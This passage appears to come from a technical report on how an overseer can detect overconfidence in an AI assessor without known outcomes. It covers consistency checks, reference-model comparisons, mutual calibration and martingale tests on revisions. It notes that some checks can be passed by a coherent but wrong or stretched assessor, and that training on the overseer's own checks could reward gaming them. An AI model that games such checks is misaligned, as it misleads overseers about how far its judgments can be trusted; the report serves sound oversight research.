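Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All of these had resolved after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o also combined the questions into related sets and checked the logic, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The table shows how strongly consistency violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

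| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did better than a general knowledge test, whose error rate correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. But there were at most 15 forecasters, and part of the correlation is because stronger models tend to be better at both tasks. The choice of measure also matters, since the correlation for expected evidence on the platform questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77 with a measure that allows for random error.

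These correlations don't show whether a particular increase in spread is justified, and some checks, such as the negation check, can't detect simple stretching. Suppose an assessor doubles all its log-odds. Its 40% and 60% for an event and its opposite become 31% and 69%, which still add up to 100%. But 40%, 30% and 30% for three possible outcomes would become 31%, 15.5% and 15.5%, which add up to only 62%, so a check with three outcomes would detect the stretching.

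The pattern is less clear with real forecasts because they are already inconsistent before they are stretched. When Yuan and colleagues stretched GPT-5.1's forecasts, the negation error rose by 61%, since stretching also magnifies existing inconsistencies, but the error on sets of several outcomes fell by 5%.

An overconfident assessor can also pass every check. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes the assessor lose money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a list of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits the whole list. If one does, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. The outcomes could be drawn from that distribution, so the impossibility argument applies again. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every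 stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly consistent but almost certainly wrong.

### Results from stronger models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 cases from the American stock market. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 related events the next day, such as a rise of more than one standard deviation. A trader betting against these probabilities could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest of the 15, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the highest. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

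The same test works when the outcomes are years away. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit from betting against it was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. That profit shows that the forecasts contradicted each other, but finding no contradictions would not have shown that they were accurate.

An overseer learns more by asking related questions in separate sessions, because a model that can see its other answers can make them consistent without having any more information about the events. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar drop for three reasoning models when related questions came in one conversation instead of separate ones.

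The result of a consistency check can depend on how the probabilities are read from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave a statement and its negation added up to 100%. The sum was off by an average of 29 points when the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to its first word, and by 12 points when the model stated a number. Easy checks may also fail to separate good models from better ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on simple checks, such as giving bitcoin a lower chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000.

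Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder test on seven models from 2026. In one item, several news sources report on whether a factory will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. In separate calls, it estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one of the sources is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together by the expected-evidence rule:

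0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points from those implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Other models were less consistent, especially on claims with several linked parts.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from contradictions that persist across wordings. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap between direct and implied answers varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.50 in log-odds. Averaging over three wordings therefore leaves a noise variance of 0.50²/3, or about 0.08. After subtracting this, Potash found a persistent gap of 0.28. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini on a single wording, but its persistent gap was only 0.11, which is compatible with zero. Averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency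 but not Gemini's.

Within each model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because when two answers to the same question disagree, at least one must be wrong. A funder could use these gaps to decide which proposals to send to human reviewers. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. The implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model.

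### What happens when consistency becomes the target

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, forcing a forecaster to be consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that would guarantee a trader the most profit, and replaces the original answer with them. It can repeat the process on the corrected forecasts. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

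| Check used for correction | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated negation errors, but doubled violations of the conditional check and made forecasts less accurate. Two of the other corrections improved the Brier score slightly. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy, or in consistency on checks the system had not used.

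Yuan and colleagues explain why a correction can fail. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The larger win can't be more likely, and the smallest correction makes both chances 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

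Yuan and colleagues made the smallest corrections that removed every contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions from 2026, which improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself, it also removed every contradiction, but the score got 4% worse. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them, rewarding it for both accuracy and consistency. This model cut contradictions by more than 80% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reward for consistency, the score improved just as much (9.7%), but more contradictions remained. Without access to the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore came largely from the reasoning, and rewarding consistency did not add to it.

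Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Training an assessor on those three checks alone could therefore reward it for ignoring the proposals, which is a reason not to train it on the same checks that an overseer uses to evaluate it. Chandak and colleagues found greater consistency after training on real outcomes, which is better evidence of progress because that training didn't reward consistency directly.

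Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversary that keeps writing new checks designed to make the assessor fail. This would make the checks harder to pass by learning a few familiar patterns, but they still couldn't expose an assessor whose overconfident probabilities are all consistent with one another.

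## Can a trusted reference assessor expose overconfidence?

Comparing an assessor with another one can sometimes expose overconfidence that its own answers may never reveal. The funder still has the old version's judgments of the same 1,000 proposals. Suppose the funder trusts the old version's calibration and uses it as a reference. The funder expects about 300 of the 500 proposals that the old version rated at 60% to succeed, and about 200 of the 500 it rated at 40%, without knowing which ones. The new version's judgments have to be consistent with those numbers.

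### Re-sorting and stretching

Let Q₀ be the old judgment of a proposal and Q₁ the new one. Suppose the new version is calibrated and knows at least as much as the old one, so that the old judgment adds nothing to the new one:

P(success | Q₁, Q₀) = Q₁.

Averaging both sides over all the proposals with the same old judgment gives

E[Q₁ | Q₀] = P(success | Q₀) = Q₀,

where the last step holds because the old version is calibrated. So the new judgments must average 60% among the proposals that the old version put at 60%, and 40% among those it put at 40%.

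An assessor that gives only 10% and 90% can do this only by splitting each group. If it moves a share x of the old 60% group to 90% and the rest to 10%, then

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.6,

so x is 62.5%. The table compares this with an assessor that only stretches the old judgments.

| | Share now at 90% | Share now at 10% | Average new judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain, old 60% group | 62.5% | 37.5% | 60% |
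| Real gain, old 40% group | 37.5% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Stretching, old 60% group | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Stretching, old 40% group | 0% | 100% | 10% |

About 200 of the proposals in the old 60% group will fail. An assessor as good as its numbers imply must identify most of them, so it has to give 10% to more than a third of the group. If a new version moves the whole group to 90%, it has identified none of the failures, and the funder can reject its numbers without waiting for outcomes. Ten proposals are enough for this check. If the gain were real, ten picked at random from the group would all get 90% less than 1% of the time (0.625¹⁰).

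The test can also detect a mixture of better discrimination and overconfidence. Suppose the new version labels its two groups 90% and 10%, but they actually succeed 75% and 25% of the time. Consider the cases that the old version rated 60%. If the new version has at least as much information as the old one, it must have put 70% of these cases in its upper group, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Its judgments of the full set of cases therefore average 66%. That is 6 points too high, and chance variation in an average of 500 such judgments is only about 1.7 points.

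Regressing the new judgments on the old ones also shows how much the new version exaggerates. The slope is 1 for a real gain, 1.6 for this mixture and 4 for pure stretching. The reciprocals of the last two, 0.625 and 0.25, are the calibration slopes, which the funder would otherwise need outcomes to calculate. For the mixture, dividing each judgment's distance from 50% by 1.6 corrects the exaggeration, so 90% becomes 75%. This works only if the new version exaggerates uniformly and has kept all of the old version's knowledge.

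### Passing by chance

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose another new version picks 62.5% of the old 60% group by lot and gives them 90%, does the same with 37.5% of the old 40% group, and gives everything else 10%. Its judgments fill in the table exactly as a real gain would. But the true success rate in its 90% group is

0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 40% = 52.5%,

and its Brier score is 0.39. That is worse than the 0.33 of the stretched version, which fails the test.

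If a new version passes with these shares, the success rate in its 90% group could be anything from 22.5% to 97.5%, because the comparison shows how many proposals changed groups but not whether the right ones did.

If the new version assigns probabilities at random on each run, running it again will expose this, because about 47% of the proposals would switch between 10% and 90%. If it re-sorts the proposals by a fixed but irrelevant cue, only editing that cue in the proposals will expose the problem.

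Sometimes no such test can help. Suppose the new version favours proposals that use a certain laboratory method. Changing the method would create a different proposal, so a different rating would be reasonable whether or not the method matters. The new version would give the same judgments whether the method doubled the chance of success or made no difference, so the funder couldn't tell from those judgments which was true. The funder would need some evidence about how such projects turn out.

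### Mutual calibration

The re-sorting test assumes that the new version has all the information the old one had. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It calls two assessors *mutually calibrated* if both would be calibrated under some possible pattern of outcomes. If no such pattern exists, at least one assessor is miscalibrated.

For the funder, this allows a range of shares instead of a single one. Let x again be the share of the old 60% group that moves to 90%, with the mirror image in the old 40% group. Let a and b be the success rates of the old 60% proposals that are now at 90% and 10%, and let c and d be the same for the old 40% proposals. Then:

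- xa + (1 − x)b = 0.6 if the old version's 60% is calibrated.
- xa + (1 − x)c = 0.9 if the new version's 90% is calibrated.
- (1 − x)b + xd = 0.1 if the new version's 10% is calibrated.

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives x(a − d) = 0.5, and subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − x)(c − b) = 0.3. Two success rates can't differ by more than 1, so x must be between 50% and 70%. Any share in that range is possible.

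The mixture above, with a share of 70%, therefore fails the re-sorting test but just passes this one. For both versions to be calibrated at that share, though, all the proposals the new version raised from 40% to 90% would, oddly, have to succeed, compared with only 86% of those it raised from 60% to 90%. A funder who thinks a higher rating from the old version can't be a bad sign may still conclude that the new version is overconfident.

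Kong and colleagues connect their condition to betting. In their example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The reference always gives 50%. The other gives 10% half of the time and 70% the other half, which averages 40%. A trader offers each of them bets that look fair at their own probabilities:

- The reference receives 50 cents if the investment doubles, and pays 50 cents if it doesn't.
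- When the other forecaster gives 70%, it pays 30 cents if the investment doubles, and receives 70 cents if it doesn't.
- When it gives 10%, it pays 90 cents if the investment doubles, and receives 10 cents if it doesn't.

The trader loses 20 cents whenever the other forecaster gives 70% and gains 40 cents whenever it gives 10%, whatever happens to the investment. The trader's average profit is 10 cents, and a tiny bonus on each bet would make both forecasters expect to gain. A trader can make such a profit exactly when two forecasters are not mutually calibrated.

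A trader could buy a bet on a proposal's success at the funder's old version's price of 60 cents and sell it at the stretched version's price of 90. This contradiction doesn't show which version is wrong. Whatever the real success rate for a group of such proposals, its distances from 60% and 90% add up to at least 30 points, so the two versions' combined error is at least that large. We can assign all of that error to the new version only if we trust the old one.

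### A correction with a guaranteed gain

When two assessors are not mutually calibrated, the method of Kong and colleagues corrects the less trusted one without any outcomes:

1. Count how often each pair of old and new judgments occurs.
2. Find every pattern of success rates for those pairs under which the reference is calibrated. Each pattern implies a success rate for each value the new assessor gives.
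3. Among these sets of implied rates, choose the one closest to the values the new assessor actually gave, and replace its values with them.

"Closest" depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, it means the smallest mean squared difference, D. In the investment example, the reference implies only that the two rates must average 50%, so the correction raises 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%. The second forecast becomes more extreme because the contradiction came from a general bias, with forecasts too low on average, rather than from overconfidence.

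The gain is certain if the reference really is calibrated. The allowed sets of rates form a convex region, because a blend of two allowed patterns is also allowed, and the true rates lie somewhere in it. The corrected values are the nearest point of that region to the new assessor's values, and geometry then gives

D(new, true) ≥ D(new, corrected) + D(corrected, true).

The correction improves the Brier score by D(new, true) − D(corrected, true), which is therefore at least D(new, corrected). Anyone can calculate this lower bound from the judgments alone. Kong and colleagues prove the same result for other strictly proper scoring rules that meet some mild conditions, and show that no larger gain can be guaranteed. If two assessors are already mutually calibrated, the method changes nothing, because the new assessor's values might be exactly right, in which case any change would make them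 worse.

The stretched version always gives 90% when the old version gives 60%, and 10% when the old version gives 40%. If the old version is calibrated, the success rates in these two cases must be 60% and 40%, so the method maps 90% back to 60% and 10% back to 40%. The guaranteed gain is 0.3² = 0.09, and the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.24.

The method is lenient in less extreme cases. The table compares it with dividing by the regression slope, which assumes that the new version has at least as much information as the old one.

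| Share of old 60% group moved to 90% | Average new judgment in that group | 90% after dividing by the slope | 90% after the method of Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

In the third row, 400 of the 500 proposals now at 90% come from the old 60% group, which contains only 300 successes. Even if the other 100 all succeed, the success rate can't exceed 400 out of 500, or 80%. The method lowers 90% to 80% and no further, because it removes only the overconfidence that would be present under every possible pattern of outcomes.

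### Experiments with language models

Language models are a natural test case because post-training usually makes a model more accurate but worse calibrated. Kong and colleagues tested three families of open models with about 8 billion parameters, using each base model as the reference for its post-trained version. The models answered multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence in each answer. The table shows results for 5,700 questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up general-knowledge exam. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy across ten bins.

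| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained | Accuracy: corrected | Error: base | Error: post-trained | Error: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 75.7% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |

The correction kept the accuracy gains from post-training and removed most of the miscalibration in two families. It was fitted on 1,531 separate questions without their answers, and after that it needed only the post-trained model.

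Using the base model as the reference removed only about half of Llama's error. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base model giving low confidence unusually often, which made it less informative. An uninformative reference can be perfectly calibrated and still rule out very little. The researchers confirmed this with a dummy reference that shuffled the answer options and gave each an equal chance, which reduced the three post-trained models' errors only to 11.5, 24.5 and 15.0 points.

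The Llama result also depended heavily on rounding. The method rounds confidence to the nearest percentage point before counting pairs. Rounding to the nearest fifth of a point instead cut Llama's error to 5.1 but raised Qwen's to 9.9. Finer rounding preserves more information but leaves fewer questions for each pair. A funder without outcomes couldn't tell which setting was best.

Averaging the base model's confidence with the post-trained model's is much simpler than the correction and gave better Brier scores. Averaging scored 0.112 for Qwen, 0.176 for Llama and 0.129 for Ministral, compared with 0.124, 0.212 and 0.148 for the correction. Averaging has no guarantee and requires running both models on every question. But it uses the base model's confidence on each question, while the correction treats all answers with the same option letter and confidence alike.

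### Two methods that trust the reference more

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a base model as the reference. Its method, DACA, reduces a post-trained model's confidence using a single number called a temperature. For yes-or-no questions, this means dividing the log-odds by the temperature. DACA chooses the temperature that brings the model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the questions where both choose the same answer.

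Leaving out the questions where the two models disagree keeps the post-trained model's confidence from being shrunk too much. Suppose a question has four options, and the base model gives only 20% to the one that the post-trained model prefers. Adjusting the temperature can't change which option ranks first, so the closest it can get to 20% is to flatten all four options to 25%. Enough questions like this would make the post-trained model badly underconfident, because it is usually the more accurate of the two when they disagree.

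DACA reduced the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on a general-knowledge exam from 23.7 to 8.6 points. A temperature fitted to a small set of known correct answers reduced it to 9.7. The reference can also be an unrelated model. Luo and colleagues used three such base models to correct GPT-4o on medical questions, where its error was 21.2 points. References with errors of 9.5, 7.0 and 4.4 points reduced GPT-4o's error to 8.0, 7.8 and 7.0 respectively, so a better reference helped only slightly.

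*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the post-trained model's confidence with one taken from the base model. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. A variant that needs less compute trains a linear map from the post-trained model's internal state to the base model's, so that the base model doesn't have to process every answer. Across five datasets and three models, the average calibration error fell from 37.0 points to 16.4, or to 18.6 with the variant. The remaining error varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 17.3 to 3.1 on trivia questions, and from 52.6 to 29.6 on SQuAD, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles.

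None of these methods was best in every comparison the studies made. In the MMLU-Redux experiment, DACA left a much larger error than Kong and colleagues' method for Qwen (9.9 points) and Ministral (9.1), but a much smaller one for Llama (4.5). Tan and colleagues compared BaseCal with DACA on multiple-choice questions, and BaseCal had the lower error for all three models (3.8 against 4.7 points, 3.9 against 7.0, and 4.7 against 5.6).

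These experiments don't show what would happen if a new model's extra confidence were justified. The table gives the Brier scores from applying each method to the funder's yes-or-no judgments. The mixture is the one with true success rates of 25% and 75%.

| New version | Uncorrected | Dividing by the slope | Kong and colleagues | DACA | BaseCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
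| Mixture | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Stretching | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Random re-sorting | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

DACA turns every 90% into 60% in all four rows. It uses only proposals where both versions favor the same answer, and on those the old version always gives 60% where the new one gives 90%. It leaves out the proposals where the versions favor different answers, which are the only evidence of a real gain. BaseCal restores the old version's probabilities. Both methods therefore protect against a bad new version but discard the gain from a good one. The other two methods keep all of a real gain, but they can't distinguish it from random re-sorting.

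### When the reference is wrong

Everything so far depends on the old version being calibrated. Suppose it was underconfident, as in the earlier example, where the proposals it put at 60% succeed 75% of the time. A new version that puts them at 75% is correct, but it fails the re-sorting test by 15 points, and the method of Kong and colleagues would undo the improvement by moving the estimate back to 60%. Ruling out an error this large in the old version takes about 61 past outcomes from proposals it put at 60%.

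Small errors in the reference matter less. Kong and colleagues prove that the improvement in the score is at least

A − B√ε,

where A is the gain a perfect reference would guarantee, B measures how far the correction moves the judgments, and ε is the reference's average calibration error. For the funder's stretched version, this guarantees a gain only if the old version's probabilities are off by less than 2.25 points on average. The bound is very cautious. Moving 90% back to 60% actually helps whenever the true rate is below 75%, so the old version could be too low by almost 15 points. In one experiment, Ministral's base model had an error of 13.5 points on common-sense questions, and the correction still reduced the post-trained model's error from 16.9 points to 5.7.

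Base models aren't always good references either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine models that reason at length before answering, and found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated. Tan and colleagues had not tested complex reasoning, which is probably closer than trivia to judging a research proposal. Zollo and colleagues instead train a predictor of how often a model's answer will match a second answer to the same question. This improved calibration on their tasks, but agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

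The old version may also have information that the new one lacks. In the earlier example where the funder would do better to combine the two versions, the new one was perfectly calibrated but moved only 56% of the old 60% group to 90%. Its judgments of that group average 54.8%, so it fails the re-sorting test by about 5 points. The direction of the gap helps identify the cause here, because stretching pushes the group's average away from the base rate, while missing information pulls it towards the base rate. But the two effects can also cancel, so an overconfident version that lacks some of the old one's information may pass.

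A funder needs some known outcomes to decide which version of a model to trust. Kong and colleagues calculated that reliably showing a base model was better calibrated than its post-trained version would take between about 50 and 200 labelled questions in eight of nine comparisons, and 750 in the ninth. Exam questions come with answers, but an AI released last year has no ten-year record of judging projects. The funder could ask it to judge projects that have already finished, if the funder can be sure that their results weren't in the model's training data.

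If the new version passes, the funder shouldn't automatically make it the reference for the next version. A version that re-sorts at random would pass, and using it as the reference would make a calibrated successor look badly underconfident.

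## What do revisions of a judgment over time reveal?

A later judgment by the same assessor can also serve as a reference. Suppose the funder gives the new version the latest progress reports every year and asks it about the same 1,000 projects. If the new version keeps becoming less confident as evidence comes in, it was probably overconfident at the start, and the funder can notice this years before the projects end.

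### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

Suppose an assessor gives a project a 60% chance of success, and a pilot study will report next year. The assessor thinks the pilot has a 60% chance of working. A working pilot would raise the assessor's judgment to 80%, and a failed one would lower it to 30%. By the expected-evidence rule, the assessor should expect its judgment next year to average 60%, the same as today's. If it expected an average of 70%, it would have a reason to say 70% now.

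More generally, let I₁ be the assessor's information today and I₂ its information next year, which includes I₁. If p₁ and p₂ are the correct probabilities given I₁ and I₂, then

E[p₂ | I₁] = P(success | I₁) = p₁.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Here the overseer sees real revisions instead of asking about hypothetical ones.

The rule is about the average revision, so a judgment can still rise more often than it falls. A calibrated assessor at 90% may raise the estimate slightly in most years, because a few large falls balance many small rises.

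Suppose only 300 of the 500 proposals rated at 90% will succeed. An assessor that follows them to the end finishes with 100% for the 300 successes and 0% for the 200 failures, which averages 60%. So its average has to fall by 30 points along the way. The table shows four possible situations after the first year. The slope comes from regressing the later judgments on the earlier ones.

| New version | Average of the 90% group a year later | Average of the 10% group a year later | Slope |
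|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Overconfident, but learning | 78% | 22% | 0.7 |
| Overconfident, and never revising | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Growing more extreme | 95% | 5% | 1.125 |

If the later judgments in the second row are calibrated, 0.7 is also the calibration slope of the earlier ones, and the funder should have read each 90% as 78%. The third row has a slope of 1 because a stubborn assessor doesn't become less confident until the outcome is known. In the last row, either the early judgments were underconfident or the later ones are overconfident, and the slope doesn't show which.

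### Later forecasts in place of outcomes

Economists have tested forecasters this way since the 1980s. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if their revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. In 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, successive revisions were positively correlated. This means a forecaster who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again, which suggests that forecasters absorbed news too slowly. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, which examined about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982, also found that forecasters avoided large, rapid changes.

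An assessor that jumps to 90% and then backs down would show the opposite pattern, with negatively correlated revisions. A single project may have too few revisions to show this, but Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pooled revisions across events to make the test more powerful. The funder has 1,000 projects to pool, though one piece of news may change the judgments of many of them at once.

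*Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) extends these tests to series of forecasts of the same event. As in the variance bound for a single round, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of rational forecasts plus their average squared error. The error shrinks as the event approaches, so the variance of the forecasts must grow. If the standard deviation of the new version's judgments falls from 40 points to 30 over a year, the first judgments were too spread out.

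Patton and Timmermann also regress a later forecast on an earlier one, which should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the later forecast is rational, it can replace the missing outcome because both have the same average given the earlier information. It can work better than the outcome because it contains less random variation. In one simulation with 100 observations and noisy earlier forecasts, a test based on the variance of the revisions detected the problem 72% of the time using the latest forecast, but only about 15% of the time using the outcomes. The latest forecast had no added noise, so this is close to a best case.

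No single test is enough. Random noise in the earlier forecasts pushes the slope below 1 and excessive caution pushes it above 1, so forecasts with both faults can have a slope of exactly 1. The variance check may still detect the problem, because the amount of caution and noise can differ between early and late forecasts.

Patton and Timmermann applied the tests to the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers. The data covered 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000, with forecasts from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. For economic growth and two measures of inflation, the combined tests rejected rationality at the 5% level. Forecasts of the GDP deflator, one of the inflation measures, varied more when the quarter was further away, whereas rational forecasts should vary less. For growth, the strongest evidence against rationality came from a regression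 that used the latest forecast in place of the outcome. The usual regressions of outcomes on forecasts often did not reject rationality.

Some of the individual results changed when Patton and Timmermann used a slightly longer sample. They also note that central banks often assume in their forecasts that interest rates will follow a set path, so a Greenbook forecast may differ from the staff's best guess. The funder should likewise check that its AI estimates the project's overall chance of success, not its chance of success if it keeps its funding.

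A sound forecasting model can also fail a test because its parameters were estimated from limited data. Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2011), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, simulated a model of the correct form with parameters estimated from 1,000 observations. A test meant to reject 5% of sound models rejected it 11.6% of the time. Allowing for estimation error reduced this to 4.6%. A small departure from a slope of 1 is therefore weak evidence against an AI, even when statistically significant.

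### Coherent but wrong

Patton and Timmermann warn that a forecaster unconnected to reality can pass any test that doesn't use outcomes. A computer could invent an economy, simulate its growth, and forecast the simulated figures perfectly rationally. Its revisions would be unpredictable and grow more varied as each date approached, but they would have nothing to do with the real economy. Hoogerheide and colleagues give a less extreme example, closer to overconfidence. In one of their tests, a model could badly misestimate the size of random shocks and still pass, because that error didn't affect the test statistic.

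Simple stretching can pass too. Suppose a calibrated assessor's judgment is 55%, and new evidence will move it to 60% or 50% with equal probability. A stretched version that puts every judgment four times as far from 50% would start at 70% and move to 90% or 50%. Its average revision is also zero, so the slope is 1 even though every judgment except the 50% is overconfident.

Strong evidence exposes the stretching because probabilities can't go beyond 0% and 100%. Suppose the calibrated judgment is 60% and will move to 90% or 30% with equal chance. The stretched version starts at 90% and has to stop at 100% or 0%, so on average it falls to 50%. The funder may therefore see no retreat during years of minor progress reports, and then a large one when the first decisive results arrive.

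### How far judgments move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it loses. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a single revision from p to p′,

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

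The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. A rational assessor's next judgment p′ equals the current judgment p on average, so the right side averages zero. Summed over the revisions in any period, expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

Suppose a judgment goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, and then to 90%. Its movement is

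0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34,

while its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. There is more than twice as much movement as reduction, but a rational assessor could easily follow this path.

Tossing two fair coins shows why. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0%, for a total movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Neither total equals the initial uncertainty, but the two are equally likely and their average does.

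A single path can prove irrationality only if it is extremely erratic. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational judgment that starts at 50% and is revised until the outcome is known would have movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time. With many paths, one can test whether the average difference between movement and reduction is zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about nine paths that start at 50% and run until the outcome is known.

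When p is 50%, the right side of the formula is zero wherever the judgment goes next. So if the new version starts at the base rate of 50% and jumps to 10% or 90% on reading a proposal, only later revisions can show whether the jump was justified. For projects at 90%, the expected excess movement is 0.8 times the average fall, so a fall to an average of 78% gives an excess of 0.096 per project.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people had made of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Price movement on the betting exchange Betfair nearly equaled the reduction in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

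Too little movement can also accompany overconfidence. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a person with strong confirmation bias reads new evidence as support for an existing belief, moves steadily in one direction, and ends up too certain. An overseer should therefore look for too little movement as well as for retreats.

### Reasoning that reinforces the first guess

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this kind of entrenchment in language models. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the reasoning supported so far. He and colleagues then fitted the line

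change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, equals the slope from regressing later judgments on earlier ones, minus 1. A rational assessor's score is zero. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, and a negative score means they tend to move the opposite way.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether an AI conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model did each task with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing view. Of the resulting 54 set-ups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 had positive scores.

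| Task | Average score per reasoning step |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper review | 0.086 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 |

At the average score for paper review, two papers initially rated 30 points apart would be rated about 2.6 points further apart after one step, and the effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, but scores for paper review were often higher than with ordinary reasoning.

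In forecasting, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. He et al. found no such link in paper review, the task closest to the funder's, so nobody has shown that the score tracks accuracy there. They suggest, plausibly, that acceptance decisions are too noisy a measure of quality.

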